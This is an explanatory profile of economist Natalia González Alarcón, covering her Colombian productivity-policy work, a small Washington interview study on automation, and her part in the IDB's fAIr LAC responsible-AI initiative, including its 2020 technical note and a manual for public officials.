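# Natalia González Alarcón: her career at the Inter-American Development Bank and her work on responsible AI

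## Who is Natalia González Alarcón, and what did she do before joining the IDB?

Natalia González Alarcón is an economist who works on artificial intelligence (AI) policy in Latin America and the Caribbean. She managed fAIr LAC, an Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) initiative to promote the responsible use of AI in the region, and by 2025 she was coordinating work on AI ethics in Latin America for UNESCO. Earlier, she advised the Colombian government on productivity policy and, as a student in Washington, interviewed drivers, clerks and shop workers about automation.

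González Alarcón worked in the Social Sector, the IDB's department for social policy. The IDB is a development bank that belongs to its member governments and lends to and advises countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. The Social Sector covers education, health, social protection, labour markets, gender, diversity and migration, according to *Cristina Pombo Rivera*, a conference biography of one of its senior advisers. *Natalia González Alarcón*, an early author note on the IDB's blogs, lists her as a consultant to fAIr LAC in the Social Sector.

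She has a bachelor's and a master's in economics from the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, and a master's in public policy from Georgetown University in Washington. These degrees are listed in the early note, in the IDB's later English note, also titled *Natalia González Alarcón*, and in the biography in the IDB's *Gobernarte 2025*, a page about technology projects in local government. None gives a year for the degrees. She was still a student at Georgetown in the summer of 2018, so she probably finished the public policy degree after that.

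Her name appears in several forms, which can complicate searches for her work. The author notes use Natalia González Alarcón, with both surnames in the Spanish manner. New America, the think tank where she spent that summer, hyphenated them as González-Alarcón, and the *Gobernarte 2025* page lists her as Natalia González. Citations can shorten the second surname to an initial, giving González A.

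Matching biographical details link these entries. New America's fellow was a Georgetown policy student working on automation, and the IDB's author has a Georgetown policy degree and a past New America fellowship on automation. The Natalia González of 2025 has the same three degrees, past work on the same IDB initiative and a UNESCO post on AI ethics. The title slide of González Alarcón's *Inteligencia artificial, una conversación social, no técnica* (2024) lists that post beside her full name. Two people are very unlikely to share all these details. The surname is common, though, so a work by "González A." needs a second detail, such as a link to fAIr LAC, before it can safely be assigned to her.

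### Productivity policy at Colombia's planning department

Colombia's National Planning Department (Departamento Nacional de Planeación, DNP) designs and coordinates national policy. *Rol del DNP en el Desarrollo Territorial* (2019), a DNP slide deck for local governments, lists public investment, technical assistance and programme evaluation among the department's tasks. One of its main tools is the CONPES document, named after the council of ministers that approves it, the Consejo Nacional de Política Económica y Social. The department says several national bodies produce these documents jointly, so no single adviser writes one.

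González Alarcón was an adviser there. According to the early IDB note, she coordinated the design and implementation of the National Productive Development Policy, mainly on capacity-building, the transfer of knowledge and technology, and innovation. The later IDB note has the same claim without "mainly", which makes her role look broader, so the narrower wording is safer.

CONPES approved the policy, *Política Nacional de Desarrollo Productivo* (document 3866), on 8 August 2016 for the ten years to 2025. It was meant to help an economy that was growing without becoming more efficient. Economists split growth into the contributions of added capital, added labour, and a remainder called total factor productivity, which reflects how well a country uses its capital and labour. Colombia's economy grew by an average of 4.2% a year between 2000 and 2014. Productivity took 0.2 percentage points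 off that figure, so extra capital and labour must have added about 4.4. In the Asian economies that the DNP used for comparison, productivity added 5.0 points over the same period.

CONPES put this down to three causes:

- Market and government failures kept firms from doing things that would have raised their productivity. A small manufacturer that cannot tell whether outside advice will pay for itself, for instance, does not buy any.
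- The country was competitive in fewer and simpler products. Goods from outside the extractive industries fell from 60% of exports in 2006 to 33% in 2014.
- Public bodies did not coordinate. Ministries, regional governments and business groups ran overlapping programmes, and nobody had clearly settled who was responsible for what.

The third cause had a long history. Colombian governments had been launching competitiveness plans since 1994, but kept changing priorities and leaving programmes running without money or backing. In 2011 the confederation of chambers of commerce found that regions had carried out, on average, less than 35% of their plans.

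Most of the instruments related to González Alarcón's three themes fall under the first cause. For technology transfer, the main one was a national programme to send specialists into firms to diagnose their management and technology, draw up an improvement plan and help carry it out. The target was to reach 8,334 firms by 2025 and train 950 productivity specialists. The government would at first share the cost, paying the organisations that delivered the advice based on the number of firms they served and the results they achieved. As more owners saw the benefit and became willing to pay, the subsidy per firm would shrink, so the same budget would reach more firms.

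That design grew out of a pilot that the DNP, the commerce ministry and SENA (the national training service) had run since 2013 with World Bank support. The 47 firms that received individual help raised their management-quality scores by 16%. CONPES called the result preliminary and reported no comparison group, so some of the gain might have happened without the help.

The innovation measures also tied public money to use or to results. The government would give firms vouchers to spend on help from universities, laboratories or consultants, and these providers would redeem the vouchers for cash. Unlike a grant to a laboratory, a voucher lets the firm choose the help it needs. The plan was to reach 3,127 firms. Business incubators and accelerators would receive payments based on how well their projects did, with a target of 6,200 firms.

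"Capacity-building" is the vaguest of the three themes in her author note. It could mean the abilities of firms, which the measures above address, or the skills of workers, which the policy addressed with separate actions. The education ministry was to design qualifications for 18 priority sectors by 2025. SENA was to steer its courses towards the skills that employers in each region's chosen sectors wanted. The labour ministry was to write a common method for measuring skill gaps, and at least ten regional commissions were to have plans for closing theirs by 2021. One target was to raise the employment rate of graduates with technical diplomas from 67.59% in 2013 to 73.11% in 2025.

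To address the other two causes, CONPES had each of Colombia's departments (its regional units) use a common method to pick a short list of promising industries, and limited the national government's sector-specific support to those industries. The DNP would check investment projects against the policy's aims before they entered the national budget, and each project needed a cost-benefit analysis.

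The policy's weak point was funding. It would cost about 3.9 trillion pesos over the decade, or 388 billion a year, and the agencies involved had 143 billion a year available. CONPES hoped to get the missing 245 billion, about 63% of the annual cost, from the regions and by redirecting existing spending, and it made the whole plan subject to yearly budgets. The policy's numbers of firms and graduates are therefore targets rather than results.

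Early criticism of the policy touched on her themes. Prieto, Mayorga and Piñeros (2018) wrote in *Limitaciones de la articulación de la ciencia, la tecnología y la innovación* that the productive development policy took over everything concerning production from a separate draft policy on science, technology and innovation, whose last version had gone unapproved in June 2016. They thought the productive development policy still lacked measures to bring universities closer to industry. This objection has some force. The vouchers do give firms a reason to approach a university, but a firm that has never worked with researchers may not know what to ask for.

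In December 2023, two years before the policy's term ended, the council issued another plan for industry, CONPES's *Política Nacional de Reindustrialización* (2023).

The opening pages of the 2016 policy list the president, the ministers, and the DNP's director and two of his deputies, but no advisers. The account of González Alarcón's role comes from her author notes, which people usually supply themselves. There is no particular reason to doubt them, though their statement that she "coordinated" implementation is best read modestly. Six public bodies put their names to the document, and the ministries of commerce and agriculture led its execution. The DNP was responsible for some actions and collected progress reports from the other bodies every six months, starting in December 2016. Her coordination most likely involved work of this kind. No source ties her to a particular instrument,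 to the choice of industries or to the financing.

The dates of her post are also inferred. She must have been involved before August 2016 to work on the design, and must have stayed for some time afterward to work on the implementation. By the summer of 2018 she was in Washington.

### Thirteen interviews around Washington

The IDB notes describe her as a fellow of New America on automation and the future of work. This was a student placement. Georgetown's Baker Center for Leadership & Governance supported four "Baker Future Fellows" from the university's McCourt School of Public Policy, who spent the summer of 2018 with New America's programme on work, workers and technology. The fellows were Vadim Abanin, González Alarcón, Matt Schwartz and Itay Weiss, and New America published their joint account that October.

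Most forecasts about automation relied on aggregate labour statistics, and few recorded what workers in the affected jobs thought. To address this gap, Abanin, González-Alarcón and colleagues studied workers whose tasks would probably change at least partly because of automation. *Local Perspectives from Workers on Automation and the Future of Work* (2018) describes how these workers understood the threat to their own jobs and to the workforce in general.

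The fellows used human-centred design, which starts from the needs and experience of the people a product or policy will affect. They spent a day with Emily Tavoulareas, formerly of the US Digital Service, the White House's technology unit, planning their main question, whom to approach and what to ask. They looked for occupations that were highly vulnerable to automation and made up a large share of the American workforce. Five groups met both criteria: retail salespeople, cashiers, office clerks and administrative assistants, truck drivers, and taxi or ride-share drivers.

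Over two weeks the fellows visited shopping malls, transport hubs, offices, hospitals and restaurants in Washington and its Maryland and Virginia suburbs. Each conversation lasted between 45 minutes and an hour. They asked people about their careers so far, plans, hopes, worries, retirement and changing jobs. They also asked what people thought of self-driving vehicles and universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone.

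They completed 13 interviews: five with professional drivers (two truckers, a bus driver, a taxi driver and an Uber driver), four with retail salespeople, three with administrative workers and one with a cashier. Nine of the 13 were men, seven were married and eight were 35 or older. The bus driver was not strictly in any of the five target groups, and only one person represented cashiers.

Abanin and colleagues reported four findings. The first was that people feared the future but did not much fear automation. Nearly all were anxious about interrupted careers, providing for their children and being able to retire, and automation was one more worry on that list.

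Second, they accepted technological change reluctantly and felt they had little power to resist it. Some thought machines might do their jobs in the distant future. Most saw that as the next generation's problem, and many expected society's need for human contact to soften any crisis. They were generally positive about the technology already in their workplaces, since it had made their jobs easier.

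The third finding was that bills, children and the effort to keep work within limits took up most of people's time and money. Few had a concrete wish to advance in their careers or change occupation, partly because they saw no reliable safety net. Nobody brought up training unprompted. The fellows noted that this fitted badly with the common assumption that vulnerable workers need large-scale retraining.

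Fourth, the interviewees still had ambitions. Some had ideas for businesses, such as medical billing or planning birthday parties, but they lacked the free time and could not take the financial risk. Others said they would do work they found more meaningful, such as helping in a homeless shelter, if they did not have to support a family.

The finding on training is the most interesting of the four and the easiest to overstate, because people who did not mention training might still take a course if it were free, close to home and led to a better job. Their silence does suggest that they were not thinking much about training. The third finding may explain why, since someone with no spare hours and no savings has little use for a course. This is a problem for any policy that relies on training, as Colombia's 2016 policy partly did, although the fellows did not make that comparison and Colombian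 workers might have answered differently.

Nearly all the interviewees also disliked the idea of riding in a self-driving vehicle, and they were at first suspicious of basic income. The fellows argued that such policies need public consent to work, so officials should hear this distrust before they settle the details. They did not conclude that lawmakers should drop either idea.

Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common any of these views are. The fellows also chose people by occupation and for variety rather than at random, and all the interviewees worked around one unusually prosperous capital. With only one cashier and three office workers, the interviews can't support comparisons between occupations either. None of the four fellows had conducted one-on-one interviews before, and they called the project preliminary. They signed the account jointly without saying who held which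 interview or wrote which part, so González Alarcón's individual contribution can't be identified from it.

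## What was fAIr LAC, and what was her part in it?

In January 2020, the IDB published a plan for using AI in the region's social services. González Alarcón was one of its four authors. The English edition, *fAIr LAC* by Pombo, Cabrol and colleagues (2020), introduced the initiative of the same name, which the bank had started in 2019. The IDB uses "responsible AI" to mean AI that puts people at the centre and whose builders and buyers look for and reduce its ethical, legal and social risks.

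Cristina Pombo led the initiative. She was principal adviser and digital lead in the Social Sector, according to her profile on the OECD's AI policy website, *Cristina Pombo*. In *The IDB is bringing responsible and ethical AI to Latin America* (2020), she gave two reasons for the initiative. One was that the region might miss out, since the consultancy PwC had estimated that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, with only 5.4% of that going to Latin America. The other was that AI might benefit a few people and repeat existing discrimination in an already very unequal region. She also saw many uses for AI, noting that 35% of the 64 million people in Latin America with diabetes had never seen an ophthalmologist.

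The bank designed fAIr LAC with a partner, C Minds, and a group of regional experts, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Gómez Mont, Del Pozo and colleagues, 2020). *Telefónica joins the fAIr LAC initiative to promote the ethical use* (Dutra-Borges de Almeida) lists Microsoft, Google and Telefónica among the regional partners and Facebook among the local ones.

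### Grants and pilot projects

The IDB paid for this work through technical cooperation, which is money for advice, studies and training that the recipient normally does not repay. The first grant, RG-T3450, was worth $0.53 million and was meant to build the bank's own skills in the ethical use of AI, beginning with the Social Sector. Early Warning System's *Fair LAC*, an entry in a database of development-bank projects, dates the vote on the grant to 24 April 2019.

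Much of the work the grant funded was written guidance. The bank's record of the 2020 plan lists RG-T3450 as the plan's source of funds. Procurement notices under the same project cover a project manual that González Alarcón also co-wrote (*Manual de IA responsable*), a method for evaluating AI products (*Developing and testing an evaluation model for data-driven and AI products*) and a *White paper on AI Regulation in Latin America and the Caribbean*.

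A second, smaller grant of $0.15 million was for pilot projects. Early Warning System lists it as RG-T3840, under the title *Design and Execution of Pilot Projects Under fAIr LAC Initiative*, with no approval date. The bank's own page has the same title and amount, but gives the number as RG-T3638 and the approval date as 14 April 2023. The two numbers probably refer to the same grant, so adding the amounts together could count it twice.

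According to fAIr LAC's website, the bank wanted to learn from real uses of AI in social services through the pilots, and to enable other places in the region to copy or expand the projects that worked. Local centres called hubs helped to run the pilots. By December 2019 there were three hubs, in Uruguay, Costa Rica and the Mexican state of Jalisco, and fAIr LAC's *Costa Rica* page later listed a fourth in Colombia.

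The first pilot addressed the problem that Pombo had described. Diabetes can damage the retina, and early detection can prevent blindness. Staff in Jalisco invited people with diabetes to three public clinics, photographed their retinas and used an AI system to look for signs of disease. A team from the state's college of ophthalmologists checked the system's findings, and patients who needed a specialist got a referral. This took one or two days, according to the bank's summary, *Implementation of artificial intelligence to improve diabetic retinopathy care*. Dutra-Borges de Almeida described the pilot as already under way when Telefónica joined, but Vocero, a Mexican news site, reported that the clinics ran it from August 2021 to March 2022. The bank approved the second grant in April 2023, about 20 months after the clinics started, so the grant cannot have paid for the launch.

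More than 1,000 patients had free eye checks, and about 100 received a diagnosis, according to Jalisco TV. These numbers are useful for a screening service, but they don't show how many people were then treated or whether fewer of them lost their sight.

fAIr LAC's *Pilots* page also lists a project on school dropout and Distancia2, a monitoring system that ran on 11 cameras in Buenos Aires. IDB staff later drew lessons from pilots in Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. Carrasco, Narita and colleagues, in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Growth in Latin America and the Caribbean*, wrote that a pilot was more likely to go ahead, and to get proper monitoring, when both the leaders and the technical staff of an organisation had committed to it. They also advised introducing ethical requirements gradually, since there were few rules or precedents to follow. Their lessons are mostly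 about how to run a pilot, and much less about whether AI improved the service.

### Her titles and dates

The IDB described González Alarcón as a consultant ("consultora") in the earlier author note, which accompanies a post about pandemic apps, so the note dates from 2020 or later. In the later English note, the IDB described her as the initiative's former "program manager". The Spanish version uses "gestora del programa", which means much the same.

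She may have started as a consultant and later become program manager, or she may have held both titles at once, since "consultant" describes a type of contract and "program manager" a set of duties. None of her biographies mentions a staff specialist post or any post in the IDB's digital-government team. They don't list her duties either, so her role in the pilots is unknown.

Her publications give rough dates for her involvement. The bank issued the 2020 plan on 30 January, and the plan describes the hubs as they stood in December 2019, so she was probably working on fAIr LAC by late 2019. By November 2023 she was writing for The GovLab, a research centre at New York University, and had probably left.

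### The 2020 technical note

The Spanish edition of the plan is *Adopción ética y responsable de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, which González wrote with Marcelo Cabrol, Pombo and Roberto Sánchez Ávalos. She is listed second on the Spanish cover and third in the bank's English record. The Spanish order is alphabetical, so her place in it doesn't reflect how much she wrote.

Cabrol and colleagues used the OECD's definition of AI. An AI system is a computer system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, to meet objectives people have set. These systems vary in autonomy. The definition covers software that follows rules written by experts as well as machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data.

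fAIr LAC would deal with any decision-support system in social services, meaning software whose results inform an official's decision or sometimes trigger an action directly. The definition was broad because the authors cared mainly about how the output is used. One of their examples is an algorithm that sets the order in which an emergency department sees patients. A patient placed last waits just as long whether a doctor wrote the rules or a computer learned them. This broad definition stops agencies from avoiding scrutiny by calling a system a simple formula, but it also covers a lot of ordinary software. In practice, the authors planned to concentrate on the risks of machine learning.

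They also wrote in 2020 that every existing application was "narrow" AI, built for a single task, and that most experts thought general AI was many years away or would never arrive. Since then, general-purpose models have learned to write software, interpret images and prove mathematical results that had been open for decades.

#### From principles to practical problems

Cabrol and colleagues acknowledged that people still disagreed about what ethical AI was. They adopted the five principles that the OECD had published in May 2019:

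- AI should contribute to inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- It should respect human rights, democratic values and fairness.
- People should be able to understand it and know when they are dealing with it.
- It should be robust and secure.
- Those who build and run it should answer for how it works.

Under the third principle, if a system harms someone's interests, that person should be able to challenge the result, with plain information about the factors and logic behind it. For example, someone who loses a benefit would need to know how the system reached that decision.

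Six countries in the region (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru) had adopted the principles, but few had worked out how to apply them. The authors therefore spent most of their analysis on the difficulties of doing so, and drew up eight groups of challenges with specialists from the region.

Two of these arise before anyone builds a system. The first is a shortage of data and skills. Social-service records sat in separate systems that could not easily share them, and poor rural areas had few records or none, so an algorithm would have the least data on some of the people who most needed help. The second is deciding whether AI is suitable. The authors warned against "technological solutionism", the writer Evgeny Morozov's term for the belief that technology can solve social problems by itself. For each project, they wanted officials to consider the risk to people's rights,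 how many people it might affect and how vulnerable those people were. Even a working system can fail if the policy around it is wrong. A school that can predict which pupils will drop out, for example, still needs a way to help them stay.

A third group of challenges comes from the data. In 2015 Amazon experimented with a recruitment system that learned from ten years of the company's hiring decisions. Each CV was labelled 1 if Amazon had accepted the applicant and 0 if not. Men dominated the industry, so the system learned that pattern and consistently recommended more men. Data can also include too few people from some groups. The paper cited a 2018 study of commercial face-analysis systems by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They found error rates of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women, a difference that a single average for everyone would have mostly hidden.

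Developers can also make mistakes in training. If they test a model on the same examples it learned from, it will look far more accurate than it is. Cabrol and colleagues compared this to a student taking an exam with the answers to hand. A good model can also get worse as the world changes, so somebody has to keep checking it.

The fifth group concerns what happens when officials start to use a system. The authors distinguished a biased output from an unequal outcome. For example, a tool that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime might pass a formal test of fairness and still, over time, further disadvantage a group that was already worse off.

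Fairness can also be tested in more than one way. Under demographic parity, each group receives a benefit at the same rate. Under equality of opportunity, equally qualified people have the same chance of receiving it, whatever their group. Suppose 100 urban and 100 rural pupils apply for 90 scholarships, and 60 of the urban pupils and 30 of the rural ones are qualified. Giving a scholarship to every qualified pupil satisfies equality of opportunity, but urban pupils then receive them at twice the rate of rural ones. Demographic parity would require 45 scholarships for each group, which means turning away 15 qualified urban pupils and accepting 15 unqualified rural ones.

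Technical work cannot settle that choice. Cabrol and colleagues thought the answer could differ between countries, and that a society might reasonably favour a group temporarily to make up for past discrimination. They called for open discussion of which definition to use. This is sensible, but they did not explain who should decide if the discussion ended in disagreement.

The sixth group, accountability, returns to the emergency department example and asks who is responsible if a patient dies because an algorithm placed them too far down the queue. The law was unclear, especially where a hospital or agency rented the software from another company. The authors also wanted people to be able to understand how models work, but their discussion of this is confusing. They defined interpretability as being able to see why a model made a prediction and what would change it, and explainability as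 the broader ability to understand the model in human terms. They then claimed that the two are inversely related, which does not follow from these definitions. They may have meant the more familiar trade-off between how easy a model is to understand and how accurate it is.

Another group concerns security. In 2016 a human error left Mexico's electoral roll, with details of about 94 million people, on an online storage service without a password. The authors recognised that this had nothing to do with AI, but wider use of AI in public services would expose more personal data to similar mistakes.

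The last group covers effects on society as a whole. A product with slightly better results attracts more users, whose data improve it further, until one company dominates the market. To limit this, the authors suggested open data and shared arrangements for managing it. They wrote only a few lines about the automation of jobs, the subject of González Alarcón's work in Washington.

They also discussed how officials respond to a system's advice. Research by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, had found that some officials ignored the advice and others combined it with their own judgement, which was often biased. Cabrol and colleagues suggested that in high-risk situations AI might serve only as an additional source of information. This would leave a person in charge, but Nesta's findings suggest it would not remove the bias.

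#### Three lines of action

fAIr LAC's first line of action was to build a diverse network, so that people from Latin America and the Caribbean could influence a debate that mostly took place elsewhere. The network included an advisory group from universities, government, business and civil society. The IDB would also set up a public observatory with a short description of each use of AI in the region's social services. An official planning a system to predict school dropout, for example, could look up who had already tried one.

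The second was training and practical experience. Public officials and entrepreneurs would get courses, guides and other tools, and the bank would support pilots with advice, money and mentors. The retinopathy project in Jalisco is an example of such a pilot. The bank gave priority to projects that other places could copy, but warned that a system built for one city or country might need changes to work in another.

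The authors developed the third line, quality and risk mitigation, in the most detail. They began with guides and voluntary self-assessment, because companies could adopt these quickly. The next step was technical standards, with an independent body to certify products that met them. The long-term aim was binding laws. Governments could prepare for these with regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials that let officials see how a technology and a possible rule work in practice.

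Starting with self-regulation was practical when few countries had any rules for AI, but Cabrol and colleagues admitted that companies' incentives can conflict with the general welfare. That concern applies to fAIr LAC itself, since some of its partners sold the technology it was writing guidance for. The planned certificates and laws would have provided an outside check, but they were the slowest parts of the plan to put in place. Cabrol and colleagues left the details of all three lines to later documents.

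### fAIr LAC+ and the work with companies

In November 2023, the bank began a new phase called fAIr LAC+, as reported in the Jamaica Observer's *IDB launches expanded platform for responsible AI in LAC*. According to the bank's press release, *IDB Launches Expanded fAIr LAC+ Platform for Responsible AI in Latin America* (2023), the new phase would help countries write AI rules, adopt the technology and train people, and would link research centres across the region. Most of this extended the 2020 plan, though help with regulation was now more prominent. González Alarcón was at The GovLab by then, and nothing connects her with the new phase.

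IDB Lab, the bank's innovation and venture capital arm, meanwhile turned to start-ups and smaller companies. Carrasco and colleagues set out a three-year project called RAI 4 Growth, and the bank posted the main documents in January 2025. The budget was $3.2 million, nearly five times the two earlier grants combined. IDB Lab would provide $1.7 million and its partners the rest. Adigital, a Spanish digital-industry association, would run most of the project. The project offered companies training, tools and certification, at first in Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Uruguay.

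In November 2025 IDB Lab published *fAIr Tech Radar* (Cruz, Mora and colleagues, 2025), a survey that scored how well prepared 75 companies in nine countries were to use AI responsibly, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.9. Companies scored highest on the technology itself, at 3.1, and lowest on its effects on society, at 2.5. Large companies scored 3.3 and the smallest ones 2.5, but the biggest corporations scored only 2.6, which the authors attributed to bureaucracy that made global policies hard to apply locally. The survey is too small to give a reliable picture of the region, since it averaged about eight companies per country. Cabrol, by then IDB Lab's chief strategy officer, wrote the foreword. González Alarcón was not among the authors.

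## What did she and her co-authors advise governments to do?

In the 2020 plan, the IDB promised guides for people who run AI projects. González Alarcón helped write one for public officials, which the bank issued on 22 September 2021. The 96-page manual, *Responsible use of AI for public policy*, explains how to plan and manage a project built around a decision-support system. Its six authors are María Hermosilla, González Alarcón, Pombo, Sánchez Ávalos, Gabriela Denis and Claudio Aracena. The bank's record does not list their individual contributions, so her share is unknown.

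The manual is for officials who formulate and lead such projects, and who may know a lot about schools or hospitals but very little about machine learning. Hermosilla and colleagues thought AI could help with complex problems if officials fitted it to a particular policy problem and dealt with the legal and ethical issues. Technical teams had a separate data science handbook, which fAIr LAC published with the OECD. The IDB (2022) put both in a package called "fAIr LAC in a box", along with a guide to auditing algorithms and ethical self-assessments for public bodies and entrepreneurs.

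The method combines the policy cycle with the AI life cycle. In the policy cycle, officials start with a problem, design a response, carry it out and evaluate it. In the AI life cycle, a team starts with a concept, gathers data, builds a model, puts it to use, monitors it and accounts for the results. The IDB's *Feasibility workshop template* (2022) places the decision-support system as one step in the policy cycle, so the project is not complete when the model works.

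The same slides set out a 90-minute workshop. The officials fill in the first five sections of a worksheet at least three days beforehand. The group then spends 10 minutes on introductions, 5 on the problem, 15 on how the institution responds to it now, 30 on the proposed AI solution and 30 on data. One slide covers ethical risks, implementation risks and social licence, but the timetable includes no separate time for them, so a busy group could easily skip them.

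### The worksheet

The worksheet is the manual's first annex. According to the credits in the IDB's *Project Design and Feasibility Sheet*, the Center for Data Science and Public Policy at the University of Chicago developed the original, and GobLab UAI (a public innovation laboratory at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile), Carnegie Mellon University and the Instituto Tecnológico de Monterrey updated it. The worksheet has ten sections, and the first two are just for the names of the project and the organisation.

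In the third section, the official defines the problem, describes who it affects and counts them. The suggested measures include the average wait for surgery and the number of students dropping out of school. The official needs these starting figures to show any improvement later. The official also explains why the problem is a priority and lists similar uses of AI elsewhere.

The fourth section is a first test of feasibility. The official considers whether the institution can act on the problem, needs partners, and has the staff and money. The English wording of the first point, "within our power", could refer to practical ability, but the Spanish edition, the IDB's *Ficha de diseño y factibilidad de proyecto*, uses "facultades", which more clearly means legal authority. The official then checks whether the data are accessible and good enough to change how the institution responds, and lists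 the risks, including a lack of social licence, meaning that the people affected may not accept the use of their data.

Objectives come fifth, and each must be measurable. Building a predictive model does not count as an objective. The official also writes down what might limit each objective, such as the budget, the law, political will or social licence.

In the sixth section, the official describes the actions the system will support, and specifies who carries them out, on whom, how often and through what channel. One example is a workshop on responsible sexuality for 13-year-olds, run by school psychology teams. This section may be the most useful part of the worksheet, since it makes officials plan how they will use a prediction. Forecasts also have to match the timing of decisions, because a yearly forecast is of little use to a team that makes decisions every month.

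The seventh section is an inventory of data. For each source, the official records what it contains, how detailed it is, how often it is updated, who is in charge of it and how it is stored. Reliable identifiers, such as national identity numbers, let a team link sources. Data from outside may need a legal agreement.

The eighth section covers the analysis, including which action it will inform and how the team will validate it. A team could test a model on historical data to see whether its predictions were accurate. It could also run a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the new approach, to see whether using the predictions improved people's lives.

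The ninth section returns to ethics and law under five headings:

- **Proportionality:** whether AI is the right way to solve the problem, and what harm it might do.
- **Social licence:** whether the people affected would approve, and what legal basis the institution has for using the data.
- **Transparency:** who should know about the project, and how they can contact the institution.
- **Discrimination and equity:** which inequalities already exist, which groups need protection and how the data may be biased.
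- **Accountability:** who answers requests for information, and who is responsible if the system is wrong.

The last section is a list of the team, which should include legal and communications staff as well as analysts.

The order of these sections is a weakness. In the data inventory, officials can list what they would like to have "in an ideal world", and the suggestions include CCTV, phone records and DNA. The detailed questions about acceptance come two sections later, when a team may already be attached to its plan. Officials also only have to predict whether people would approve, which they could do without speaking to anyone affected. The worksheet has no pass mark, so a keen official can give poor answers and still go ahead.

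### The project director's checklist

The worksheet is mostly for deciding whether and how to start. The IDB's *Lista de verificación para el director del proyecto*, the manual's third annex, covers the whole life of the system. It lists 29 tasks in five stages for the person responsible for decisions. The last task in each stage is to confirm that the technical team has completed its own checklist.

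During design, the director defines the problem in terms an outsider can understand, talks to the staff who deal with it now, contacts institutions that have tried something similar and gets a commitment from senior management. During data collection, the director explains to the technical team how the institution gathered its records and what the variables mean. The director also approves the target variable, which the model will predict, and records what the project gains and loses by removing a variable or filling in missing values.

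When the team builds the model, the director should judge it on fairness as well as efficiency and effectiveness, and choose one that the institution can afford to run. The IDB's *Recommendations for the project manager* (2022) adds that the manager should ask for an analysis of each population subgroup and agree with the technical team on how much bias is acceptable. Deciding how much bias is acceptable takes more than technical expertise, as does the choice between definitions of fairness in the 2020 plan.

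Nine of the 29 tasks concern use and monitoring, more than any other stage. The director trains the staff who will use the system, gives them a manual and a way to report problems, keeps a log of results and sets aside money for maintenance. There must also be a simple administrative process for correcting errors that affect people. In the final stage, accountability, the director reports regularly on the system's effects in plain language and answers people who ask about their own results.

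### An illustration: predicting which pupils will leave school

Suppose an education ministry wants to predict which pupils will leave school early, so that it can offer them mentors. The ministry and the figures are invented. The table shows how answers to the worksheet's questions could stop or change the project. The worksheet has no pass mark, so the consequences of each answer are a matter of judgement.

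| The ministry's answer | A sensible response |
|---|---|
| It has no legal basis for using pupils' records this way. | Stop until it has one. |
| Most of those who leave live too far from a secondary school. | Drop the model and pay for transport. |
| Schools have no mentors or other help to offer. | Set up the help first. |
| Schools report attendance only once a year. | Collect it monthly, or the warning will come too late. |
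| Pupils get a new identity number when they change schools. | Fix the records, or transfers will look like dropouts. |
| Parents fear that teachers will give up on pupils on the list. | Consult the parents, limit who sees the list, and stop if they still object. |
| The objective is "to build an early-warning model". | Replace it with a result, such as cutting the share who leave from 5% to 4% in two years. |

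If the answers to these questions support the project, the ministry still has to compare the model with what schools already do. The IDB's *Responsible use of AI for public policy* (2022), a checklist for technical teams that shares the manual's main title, recommends comparing costs and benefits with the status quo where possible. It also says teams should explain how false positives and false negatives would affect people's lives.

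Suppose 500 of 10,000 pupils will leave school this year, and there are mentors for 1,000. Teachers currently choose the 1,000, and their list includes 250 of the pupils who would leave. The model's list includes 300, so it misses 200 pupils who will leave and gives mentors to 700 who would have stayed anyway. If mentoring persuades one in five of those who would leave to stay, it keeps 50 pupils in school with the teachers' list and 60 with the model's. The ministry has to decide whether ten more pupils justify the cost of the system and the use of everyone's records.

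The average may also hide a gap between towns and rural areas. Suppose 350 of the 500 pupils live in towns and 150 in rural areas. The model finds 255 of the urban pupils (73%) but only 45 of the rural ones (30%), perhaps because rural schools keep poorer records. If teachers had found 75 of the rural pupils, the new system would improve the national figure but leave rural areas worse off. The ministry could keep using teachers' referrals in rural schools until the data improve.

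### Two blog posts

González Alarcón had made a similar argument about pandemic apps a year before the manual, in *¿Ya tenemos suficientes apps?* ("Do we have enough apps yet?"). One IDB author page lists it under her name, and another lists it under Ignacio Cerrato, who leads the emerging technology team in the bank's IT department. The full text is headed *Un análisis del panorama de herramientas digitales en respuesta a la pandemia*. It probably dates from August or September 2020, because its data run to 4 August and it refers to almost six months of emergency.

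They searched app stores for apps made specifically for COVID-19, and found more than 530 worldwide and 85 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Most of the region's apps came from governments. Many gave out information or helped people check their symptoms, but only three offered telemedicine, and few helped hospitals manage laboratory tests and resources. So the region seemed to have too many apps of some kinds and too few of others.

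Four Mexican states had apps with the same functions as the national one. If some residents report symptoms to the state and others to the national government, neither gets complete data. González Alarcón and Cerrato advised governments to coordinate, explain clearly how they would use personal data and begin with unmet needs. In their view, apps would work only as part of a wider public health strategy. *Digital epidemiological surveillance*, a later study of these apps, concluded that contact tracing in future health crises should not depend exclusively on mobile devices.

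The two authors acknowledged that they had classified the apps from public descriptions and images, which were often vague. They also counted apps rather than users. A reader commented below the post that a few apps had most of the users and many others were copies. That supports their point about duplication, but it also makes a count of apps a poor measure of how many people got help.

She also co-wrote a note on privacy in the pandemic, *¿Es la privacidad de los datos el precio que debemos pagar*, with Cabrol, Pombo and the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates. They argued that governments had to respect individual choices about privacy even when the risk to public health was greatest.

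The second blog post is about evaluation and is titled *La adopción de soluciones de inteligencia artificial sigue creciendo, pero ¿alguien las está evaluando?* (roughly, "The adoption of AI solutions keeps growing, but is anyone evaluating them?"). The IDB lists it under González Alarcón's name, but the text has no byline, so there may be co-authors. It probably appeared in November 2022, because the IDB's blog listing places it just after a post for 5 November and the post's latest figures are for 2021.

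According to the IDB post, AI adoption in Latin America rose from 41% to 47% in a year. As a warning, the post describes a heart-disease score from the Framingham Heart Study in the United States. About 80% of the data came from white people, and the score worked well for white patients but not for African Americans. This simple rule went wrong for decades, and a complex model might be even harder to check.

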